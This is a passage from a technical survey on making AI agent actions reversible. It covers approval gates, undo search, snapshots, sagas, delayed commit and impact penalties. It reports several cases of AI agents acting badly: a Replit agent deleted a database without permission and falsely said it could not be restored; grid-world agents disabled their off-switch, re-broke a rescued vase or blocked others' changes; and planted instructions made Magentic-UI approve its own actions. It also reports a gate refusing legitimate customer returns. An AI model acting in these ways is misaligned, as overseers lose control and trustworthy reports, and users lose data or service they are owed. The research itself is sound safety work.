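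For each recorded call, they worked out whether the gate would have required human approval. They compared the gate with a simple read/write rule, which requires approval for any call that changes something. Their gate also has a session guard, which tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once the agent has read data, every call that could send data out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, because the requested address can contain the data.

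The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the result to a particular call in 29 of them. The gate would have prompted for all 29 calls, and the read/write rule for 18. On the benign runs, the gate would have prompted 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run for both.

All 11 extra catches come from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace and depend on treating web fetches as a way for data to leave. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web fetches as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 of the 29 calls and issued 1,891 prompts on the benign runs. Without the web rule, the five-class gate caught no more attacks than a two-class read/write gate and issued four fewer prompts in 1,209 runs. A developer could probably get most of the benefit by adding the web rule to a read/write gate.

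The gate's settings partly explain why the finer classes contributed so little. The gate required approval for R2, R3 and R4 calls alike and had no pre-approved budget for R2, so the differences between those classes had no effect. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of approval requests but missed more attacks. A rule that required approval only for high-severity calls needed 1,087 approvals on the benign runs and caught 9 of the 29 attack calls.

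Waghmare and Sufi describe other limits of the replay. The runs are recorded, so the count continues past the point where a human might have refused and changed the rest of the run. All the runs come from one model. The replay also does not test the registry's ratings, because the 106 benchmark tools are different from the 536 in the registry and the researchers had to classify them separately. The gate interrupts often, even on benign work. Of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question, and people who face too many questions may stop reading them.

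### Searching for a way back

POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, searches for a sequence of calls that would undo what the agent is about to do. A human curator first describes each tool that makes changes, using five types of relation. The curator gives each relation a weight w, above 0 and at most 1, to show how confident they are in it.

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
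| T1, inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| T2, bounded | The tool can undo its own effect if a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3, compensation | Another tool undoes the effect at a cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4, consumption | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5, external effect | The effect leaves the system, as an email does | 0 |

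The loss is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that the curator assigns to what compensation leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR goes through these steps:

1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls made so far, ignoring what the language model believes about them.
2. It goes through the proposed calls, starting with the last, and looks for a relation that undoes each one.
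3. It gives the whole undo sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. It refuses the proposal if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an agent proposes two changes. The first has an exact inverse with a weight of 0.95, so it scores 0.95. The second can be cancelled for a fee, with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The sequence takes the lower score, 0.72, and POLAR refuses it. The average, 0.835, would have passed. Using the lowest score prevents an agent from hiding a permanent change among many easily reversed ones.

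The rule does not account for how many steps involve a loss. Ten bookings that each score 0.81 would pass together, even though undoing them would cost ten cancellation fees. POLAR adds up the losses only when choosing between undo sequences that have already passed.

The score also combines the curator's confidence in an undo with the undo's cost, as the reachability measure combined time and probability. A score of 0.72 can mean that the curator is fairly confident of an undo that costs something, or unsure about an undo that costs nothing. An operator might accept the fee but want to investigate the uncertain undo before going ahead. In practice, the score works much like a set of classes, because across 979 approved plans it took only four values (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81), each of which came from one type of relation or size of loss.

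### Why airline agents improved and retail agents got worse

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in the airline, retail and telecom domains. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, with and without the gate, and measured the average task reward, which is higher when the agent completes more tasks correctly. The reward was higher with the gate in 8 of the 18 combinations.

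| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Retail, no gate | Retail, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.277 | 0.387 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.478 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

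In retail, POLAR mostly refused returns, exchanges and cancellations, because the curator had marked these tools as having external effects. But customers often ask for these things, just as the principal in the earlier example wanted an irreversible change to the 40 log files. Kang and colleagues consider refusals of such requests a plausible explanation for the losses, though they did not log which of the refused calls a customer had authorised.

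The airline gains may not come from the undo search. The airline rules contain no T1 relations, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number and so never restores the old reservation exactly. When the researchers limited POLAR to T1 relations, it therefore refused almost every change. This restricted version raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in the same set of tests. The two figures come from separate runs and their margins of error overlap, so they don't show that refusing almost every change is better. But the whole gain could have come from stopping a weak agent from changing bookings, since such an agent may do better on some tasks by changing nothing.

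A higher reward also doesn't show that the gate prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 refused calls as harmful or harmless. The reward falls when the gate refuses a legitimate return, even if the refusal causes only inconvenience, and stays the same when the gate stops a damaging call in a task the agent would have failed anyway. POLAR never ran the undo sequences it found, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked.

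The two models with the highest airline scores did worse with the gate, which is discouraging for using it with today's much stronger agents. Kang and colleagues warn against extrapolating, because each domain has only six models and the ungated score appears on both sides of the comparison.

In retail, asking the customer for consent might work better than refusing. POLAR has a setting for this, but Kang and colleagues withhold its results because their records conflict. The setting can also mistake an ordinary request for consent, because it searches the customer's last three messages for words on a list that includes "ok" and "please". A customer who wrote "please check my booking" could appear to have agreed to a cancellation.

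### Letting a model judge the unclear cases

Declared relations work poorly for an agent that uses a web browser, because its main tool is a click, which can open a menu or make a payment depending on the page. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and edits files. The developer labels each type of action as always, never or maybe irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is labelled "always", but scrolls without asking because scrolling is labelled "never". Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", so a separate language model decides whether the user has to approve it.

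Unlike a registry, the model can rate pages that nobody has rated yet. But a reviewer has no fixed rule to inspect, and the model may rate a similar click differently next time.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the prototype in 24 adversarial scenarios, including planted instructions and fake browser updates, and no attack succeeded against the default settings. This does not show that the judge is accurate, because the agent also ran in an isolated environment, used a browser without the user's passwords and needed approval for new plans. When the researchers switched off the protections, planted instructions made the agent log in to its own control interface and approve its own actions. In a separate study with 12 users, half thought the system should not have asked before adding an item to a shopping cart, which a user can easily reverse.

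Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with alternatives that included a language-model critic adapted from InferAct, an earlier method that reasons about what the user intended. POLAR earned a higher reward than the critic with all six models in the airline domain, but the critic did better with five of the six in retail and five in telecom. This is only a rough comparison between declared relations and a model's judgement, because the critic had more context and Kang and colleagues did not check that their version reproduces InferAct. Still, the retail result is what one would expect if the main question there is whether the customer wanted the change.

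### A ratio for a whole set of tools

The ratings so far apply to one call or a short sequence. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use ratings to describe a whole task. They study users who change their minds while an agent is working, and ask how much of its work the agent can still revise. They put each tool in one of four classes:

- Idempotent tools, such as a file reader, leave the world unchanged.
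- Reversible tools have an exact inverse.
- Compensable tools have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable.
- Irreversible tools have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

The reversibility ratio of a task T is

ρ(T) = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of all available tools).

If an agent has three search tools, three drafting tools with an exact undo, one tool that sends email and one that makes payments, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. Anyone can work this out before the agent starts.

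But the ratio is based on the number of tools, not on how often the agent uses them. Adding 12 search tools to the example raises it to 18/20, or 0.9, although the agent can still send the same emails and make the same payments. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable adverse effects. For 20 actions and a ratio ρ of 0.75, the formula gives a minimum average of 5. An agent that searches 18 times, sends one email and makes one payment takes only 2 such actions. The formula is reliable only if the agent uses every tool about equally often.

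They tested the idea with simulated tools they had labelled themselves. In each run, a user's revision contradicted something the agent had already done. A language model then scored the outcome from 1 to 5.

| Reversibility ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the revision from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Agent undid the conflicting work and replanned | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
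| Agent continued without undoing anything | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |

Zhai and colleagues report that revisions are easier to absorb when the ratio is higher, but their table shows only that having any compensable or irreversible tools made revisions much harder. Having more of these tools did not make them steadily harder. The gap between the first two rows is 0.19 when every tool is idempotent or reversible, then 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 as the ratio falls. (Their text gives 0.87 for the last gap, which does not match the table.) The design may explain the lack of a steady trend, because the revision arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, so the agent had only one such action to deal with, whatever the ratio.

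Zhai and colleagues' labels also conflict with those of the other systems. They call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi rate an email to outsiders R4 and POLAR gives it a score of 0. The conflict over the word "idempotent" is more hazardous. Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that have no effect on the world, but in MCP an idempotent tool may change things, as long as repeating the call adds no further change. A developer who copied MCP's hint into Zhai and colleagues' scheme could therefore put a permanent deletion in the no-effect category.

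Whatever the ratio, they recommend changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last, because a better planner cannot undo an irreversible step once an agent has taken it.

### Who rates, and how long a rating lasts

A tool's provider knows best what the tool does, but has a reason to make it look harmless, since a read-only label means fewer interruptions for customers. An outside rater has less to gain but cannot see how each company has set the tool up. That setup affects even MCP's open-world hint. According to Model Context Protocol, "external" may mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond the corporate network, depending on where the server runs. The company that runs the agent knows its own backups and permissions, so it is best placed to decide whether a call is R1.

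Someone other than the rater then has to check the rating, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Waghmare and Sufi call for a study in which several people rate the same tools independently, using the same effect boundary, before any discussion. POLAR can use a language model to draft relations for a new tool, but a draft takes effect only after the curator approves it. Kang and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes curators make.

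The effect of a mistake depends on the system. If a tool is missing from Waghmare and Sufi's registry and has no trusted hints, it is rated R4, so the omission leads only to an unnecessary question. POLAR also refuses a change if the curator hasn't listed a way to undo it. But if the curator records that a booking can be cancelled and forgets to record that booking also sends a message to a third party, POLAR may approve it.

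A correct rating can later become wrong. Waghmare and Sufi warn that records become outdated when tools or deployments change, and they tie all their counts to one version of the registry. The hints may also change, since a Model Context Protocol group is considering six proposals to revise them.

A provider can also change a tool's correct rating without changing its name. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, so a customer who can cancel a deletion in that time may be able to treat it as R1. The opposite change would be more dangerous. If a provider stopped keeping deleted data, a command rated R1 would become R4, while its name, arguments and registry record stayed the same. The classifier would keep allowing the command until somebody updated the record. The surest way to detect such a change would be to delete some test data and try to restore it.

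## Testing whether an undo restores the earlier state

A simple test is to delete test data and restore it, but the result depends on how the undo works and what the tester compares afterwards. Software can save the old state before a change, compensate for the change with a second action, or delay the change until a check has passed.

### Saving the old state first

A snapshot is the simplest way to capture the prior state. The software works out what an action may change, copies that to a place the action can't reach, confirms that the copy exists and only then runs the action. If the result is wrong, it writes the copy back. The loss of PocketOS's backups showed why the copy's location matters.

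*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design for agents that includes snapshots. The language model runs in one process and can only propose actions. A second process, which the model cannot modify, checks the proposals and carries them out. Before a destructive action, a component of the second process called Chronicle saves the state that the action would destroy. Fokou reports that the system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, but that result tests the checks and not whether Chronicle can restore what it saved.

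A snapshot restores only what it contains. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, measured what remains after a programmer uses standard Git commands to undo an agent's work. They scripted five runs in which an agent takes a bad step. In each run, they undid the step and checked whether the task could continue. They compared three Git methods with their own system, Cordon, over 15 trials.

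| Recovery method | Median number of differences left | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

The first two methods leave behind files that Git was not tracking. The clean command deletes most of these files, but Git does not restore all file permissions, so the task could not continue after a run that changed them. A tester who looked only at the median would have missed those three failures. The researchers chose the five runs themselves, so the results are better evidence of gaps in Git's recovery than of Cordon's reliability elsewhere.

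Snapshots also work only on systems that the principal controls. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a snapshot-based "rewind" for agents, warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

### Compensating for each step

A hotel's booking records are one such outside system. The agent can't restore them from an old copy, but it can cancel the booking. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a general method for this kind of undo, called a saga. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies it to language-model agents.

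A saga splits a task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. The developer defines a compensating action for each step in advance, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁. In Chang and Geng's example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there and then a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still owe cancellation fees, which are a residual loss because they remain after all available recovery and compensation.

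Compensating actions have to run in the reverse order of the original actions. Suppose an agent changes a server's timeout from 60 seconds to 30 and then from 30 to 10. If the agent reverses the second change first, the timeout goes to 30 and then back to 60. If it reverses the first change first, the timeout goes to 60 and then ends at 30, which is wrong. The algorithm that Zhai and colleagues give for agents whose users change their minds goes through the actions from oldest to newest, so a literal implementation would make this mistake.

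Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on scheduling problems, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner. Nobody made or cancelled a real booking, so the results concern how well the system keeps track of a plan, not whether its compensating actions would work.

*STRATUS*, a system of language-model agents that repairs cloud services, uses undo so that its agents can try one repair after another. According to AgentWiki, an online knowledge base, the system has an undo agent that provides the rollback. A summary of *STRATUS* reports that it performed at least 1.5 times as well as earlier repair agents on benchmarks. That figure covers the whole system, including how well it finds faults, so it doesn't measure how often the undo succeeds.

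### Holding changes back until a check

Cordon avoids much of the need for an undo by delaying the changes:

1. While the agent works, Cordon puts its file changes in a private copy of the workspace. The agent reads from this copy, so it can build on its own changes. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
2. Cordon checks all the pending changes and messages together, using a record of which data each one came from.
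3. If the checks pass, Cordon writes the changes to the real files and releases the messages. If they fail, it discards both.

Checking a task's pending changes together can reveal harm that is hard to spot in a single command. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it was allowed to delete files. Cordon stopped the task because the number of pending deletions exceeded a set limit. Chen and colleagues report that Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 of their risky workflows, while their imitations of existing defences stopped only 14 in time. The perfect score is not surprising, because they built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon is designed to check.

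Delaying an action is a problem when the agent needs an outside service's response to continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines delay with compensation. When an agent books a trip, the system makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately, so the agent receives real confirmations. It holds back the confirmation email because it can't be unsent. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

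To test this, they ran a workflow that included sending an email and had to be abandoned partway through. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure, such as a broken tool or a timeout. The email should have stayed unsent in every trial.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore the agent's checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled wrongly | 300 |
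| Atomix | 0 |

The saga failed so often because no compensating action can unsend an email. Atomix prevented all the mistaken emails, but only when the email tool had the right label, so delayed commit depends on the accuracy of the ratings discussed in the previous section. Two older methods also prevented them all, after the researchers wrote extra code to connect them to the email tool. In a second set of 500 trials, where the email should have gone out, every method sent it.

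Delayed commit can still leave a task half finished. If a task ends with two irreversible messages, Atomix releases them one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has been sent. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the outside services could prevent this, by coordinating to accept both messages or neither.

### Other people's later work

An undo usually happens some time after the mistake, and other people may have changed the same data by then. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to those later changes. In their first experiment, an agent edited a text file, a second writer sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

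| Recovery method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write back the whole saved file | Restored the original | Restored the original and erased the later edit | Restored the original and erased the later edit |
| Write it back only if nobody has edited the file since | Restored the original | Stopped, leaving both edits | Stopped, leaving the file as it was |
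| Three-way merge | Restored the original | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | Stopped, leaving the file as it was |

A three-way merge compares the saved original, the version the agent produced and the current version of the file. If the agent changed the first paragraph and a colleague later changed the third, the merge puts back the old first paragraph and keeps the new third one. If both changed the same line, the software cannot determine which words to keep, so a person has to decide.

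Each result was the same in all four versions of the test file. These differed only in their characters and line endings, so "4 of 4" is closer to one test repeated than to four independent tests. But the erased edit was not a rare accident, because writing back a whole file always erases whatever someone has added since the snapshot.

The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database system. An agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Dropping the table undid the agent's action but also erased the row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a tester who compared only the states before and after would have recorded a perfect recovery.

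Testing an undo therefore means checking both that the agent's change is gone and that legitimate work done since is still there. One check alone is not enough, because restoring an old snapshot would pass the first and doing nothing would pass the second. The two cautious methods in the table often protected the colleague's edit by leaving the agent's mistake in place, so somebody still has to fix it.

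One method passed both tests in SQLite when the later change was to a different row. The researchers saved a row's old value before the agent updated it, then wrote that value back only if the row still held the agent's value. Later changes to other rows survived. If someone had since changed the same row, the newer value stayed. SQLite's ROLLBACK command could not undo the update because the tool had made it permanent before returning a result.

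### A documented undo that loses information

A well-known way to undo a Git commit, which is a saved set of changes in a project's history, is a "soft reset". It moves the history back by one commit and leaves the files unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi's registry rates the commit tool R1, or restorable, partly because of this command. The soft reset worked for ordinary commits.

The undo failed when the agent committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work. The reset restored the history and the files, but not the markers that show a merge is in progress. Without them, Git would record the next commit as ordinary work and lose the link to the second line of work. The snapshots Cordon takes around commands also miss these markers, because to save time it leaves out Git's own folder, where they are stored.

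The command also went wrong when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. Moving back by one removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

In all these experiments, the later change was complete before the recovery began, so they do not cover people working at the same time. Atomix addresses part of this problem by making a change final only when earlier work on the same item has finished, and cancelling the change if the item no longer matches what the agent read. Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents issue conflicting instructions about the same orders, such as cancelling an order and changing its delivery address. There were about five conflicts per run without protection, and none in 100 runs with Atomix. Atomix protects only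 changes made through it, so a colleague who edits an order directly could still cause a conflict.

### Recovering a closed browser tab

What an undo restores can also depend on software that the agent's developer didn't write. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and used the browser's command for reopening it.

| How the page stored the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
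|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box, saved for the browser session | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box, saved locally after every change | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box, only the first edit saved locally | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich text editor, not saved | Empty | Empty |

When the researchers opened the page's address again instead of reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox also lost the unsaved text. They controlled Safari through its normal desktop interface but ran the other two browsers without a visible window, so the differences in results may not all come from the browsers themselves. The drafts were short test texts on a local page.

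Closing a tab destroyed a draft in some cases and did no lasting harm in others. The registry gives the action a single rating, R3, because it has no information about which editor is open. A company could safely use a lower rating for a page that saves every change, after confirming through testing that the draft comes back in the browser its agents use.

### Rolling back the agent's memory

Many agent systems save checkpoints of the agent's conversation, plans and results so far. Zhai and colleagues call this the agent's epistemic state and distinguish it from the world state, which includes everything the agent has changed outside itself. Software can easily restore the epistemic state because it is only data, but it can restore the world state only as far as the agent's actions can be undone.

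Rolling back only an agent's memory can make things worse. An agent that returns to a checkpoint from before it sent an email has no record of sending it and may send it again. This explains the 200 mistaken emails in the test of checkpoints, where the agent repeated calls after a tool failed or timed out. In another of Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, on simulated retail tasks with frequent faults, agents finished 16 of 30 tasks cleanly with checkpoints and 17 of 30 with Atomix, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have seen little reason to prefer either.

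Language models can lose track of the state of the world even when nothing has been rolled back. In one of Chang and Geng's scheduling problems, a driver called Pat had reached the airport by 12:40, and news of a traffic accident arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1 responded with a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport at 1:05. SagaLLM guards against this by recording completed actions in a permanent log, which is kept outside the model and cannot be rewritten by a new plan.

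A log can also be incomplete if the system crashes between sending a message and recording that it did so. After a crash, Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for review, since sending a payment twice could be worse than sending it late.

### When the agent says the data is gone

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using a Replit coding agent when it deleted a database without permission. The agent wrongly told him that nobody could restore it. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew that the company's checkpoints had reversed the deletion, and that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer.

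The false answer came after the damage, but it could have made the damage worse. An owner who believes that data is gone may spend days rebuilding it, as Crane began to do at PocketOS, or overwrite a copy that could still be recovered. If a gate used the agent's word to decide whether an action could proceed, it would allow a deletion that the agent wrongly called reversible.

Replit responded by making its agent search the company's documentation before it answers such questions. That should help with facts the agent lacked, such as the existence of the checkpoints. It would not have helped with the Git merge, because the documented undo was incomplete. Restoring a checkpoint into a separate copy of the database and checking for the records would have been a more reliable way to answer Lemkin's question.

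## Measuring change against a baseline

In the SQLite test, a comparison with the starting state missed the loss of someone else's row. Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects without the full advance list that Weld and Etzioni's planner required. When an agent changes its environment, they subtract a penalty from its reward, and an impact measure sets the size of the penalty.

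Krakovna and colleagues split an impact measure into two choices. The baseline is the state that serves as the comparison, and the deviation measure gives the distance from it. At step t, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at that moment, d is the deviation measure and β sets the weight of the penalty.

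Suppose an agent has to cross a room and the shortest path goes through a vase. The reward for saving a few steps is smaller than the penalty for breaking the vase, so the agent walks around it. An agent that makes an omelette also breaks things, but the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. The penalty applies equally to the vase and the eggs, so only the size of the reward distinguishes wanted from unwanted breakage.

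### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Suppose an agent is penalised for differences from that state, and colleagues add 200 records to a shared database while it is working. The agent can lower its penalty by deleting the new records or blocking the colleagues. This is interference, where an agent stops changes that others make.

A second option is inaction since the start, the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The 200 records would exist either way, so they no longer count. But this baseline also penalises the agent for succeeding at its task. If the task is to rescue a file from an automatic cleanup, the file's survival remains a deviation at every later step, because the file would be gone without the agent. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can avoid further penalties by offsetting, which means undoing the benefit of its own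 task, in this case by deleting the file.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction to prevent this. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is then penalised once for the rescue, when it happens, and deleting the file afterwards does not cancel that penalty.

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent schedules a database deletion for midnight, the database looks the same immediately afterwards as it would if the agent had done nothing, and by midnight the loss is part of the baseline. Both research groups therefore simulate two futures in which the agent takes no further action, one with its latest action and one without it, and compare them. The simulation helps only if its model of the environment predicts the deletion.

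### Two measures of deviation

To account for the amount of damage, which plain reachability ignores, the relative reachability of Krakovna and colleagues averages the loss over all states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, x ranges over S, and R is the reachability function defined earlier. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

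Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need not include the real task. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue them:

d_AU(s, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and i runs through the goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The 2019 version divides by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) instead of n, so that the units of the rewards matter less. The reasoning is that breaking factory equipment makes many possible goals harder to achieve, probably including the designer's true goal, even if nobody has written that goal down correctly.

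Krakovna and colleagues illustrate both calculations with a room containing two vases. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only vase 1 intact, only vase 2 intact, and both broken. Nobody can repair a broken vase. With no discount for delay, a state's reachability is 1 if the agent can reach it and 0 if it can't. The agent can reach all four states at the start but only two after breaking vase 1, so relative reachability gives 2/4, or 0.5. If it then breaks vase 2, it can reach one fewer state than if it had done nothing at that step, which gives 1/4, or 0.25.

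In an example of attainable utility with three auxiliary goals and a discount factor of 0.9, one point at every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Auxiliary goal: 1 point for each step that ends with | Value after doing nothing | Value after breaking vase 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase 1 intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Vase 2 intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Vase 1 broken | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The last goal is worth 9 after doing nothing because the agent can still break the vase one step later. The penalty is 11/3, or about 3.67. If the agent then breaks vase 2, only the value of the goal of keeping that vase intact changes, by 10, so the penalty is 10/3, or about 3.33.

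The two measures differ in how they penalise repeated damage, as well as in their units. Attainable utility penalises the second broken vase almost as much as the first, while relative reachability penalises it half as much. Each further vase would add half the penalty of the one before, because every break halves the number of reachable states. The relative reachability penalty is therefore noticeably larger for two broken vases than for one, but barely larger for 21 than for 20.

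The agent's gain on the last goal also raised the penalty. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that prevents its operators from switching it off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

### Tests in small grid worlds

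Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in simple grid worlds. They scaled the results so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 was the behaviour each world was designed to expose.

In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the starting state as baseline, it scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, because it removed the sushi to stop the person from eating it. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1.

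In another environment, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The unpenalised agent scored 0.98. Discounted relative reachability scored 0 when the baseline was inaction since the start, because the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and then put the vase back to break. The undiscounted version avoided this because moving the vase is reversible and so incurred no penalty to offset. Every measure did well with the stepwise inaction baseline.

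In both worlds, the agent behaved worse with a badly chosen baseline than with no penalty. These failures are convincing because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and reported the best result. The successes are less convincing because the researchers chose β using a score of the designer's true preferences, which an operator with a new task would not have.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

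| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Attainable utility, inaction since the start | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
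| The same, counting only losses | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction since the start | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

Relative reachability failed two tests here, but Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five if it uses stepwise inaction as the baseline and penalises gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for using goals instead of states. The off-switch result also depends on the implementation. With the starting state as the baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, but the agents in Krakovna and colleagues' version did not.

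All the penalised agents in the table had a perfect model of their world. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned by trial and error, and compared only the next step, disabled the off-switch. The researchers calculated that this incurred a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250.

### SafeLife

These worlds were tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

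In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. Side effects were changes to green cell patterns, which the task reward did not measure. Computing values for many random goals was impractical with billions of states, so they used a single auxiliary goal. They collected images of the game while the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress each image into one number, which became the auxiliary reward.

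| Task | Side effects, relative to the same agent without a penalty | Reward, relative to the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The researchers also tried a cruder method, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. In two of the three tasks without random cells, this prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation, though the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward under this penalty. That fits the grid-world evidence that a starting-state baseline is suitable only when nothing but the agent changes the world.

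The results are encouraging but hard to explain. In the small worlds, agents with more auxiliary goals had caused fewer side effects, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They also tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Scores in place of attainable goals

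Nobody can list every state of a company's software or compute the best possible value of a goal within it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace each Qᵢ with a score qᵢ from an overseer, such as a smaller language model. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

U(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

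where U is the agent's own rating of the action, a₀ is a cautious baseline action and λ is the weight of the penalty. After each step, the software changes λ by η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With η and α both at 0.1, a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01.

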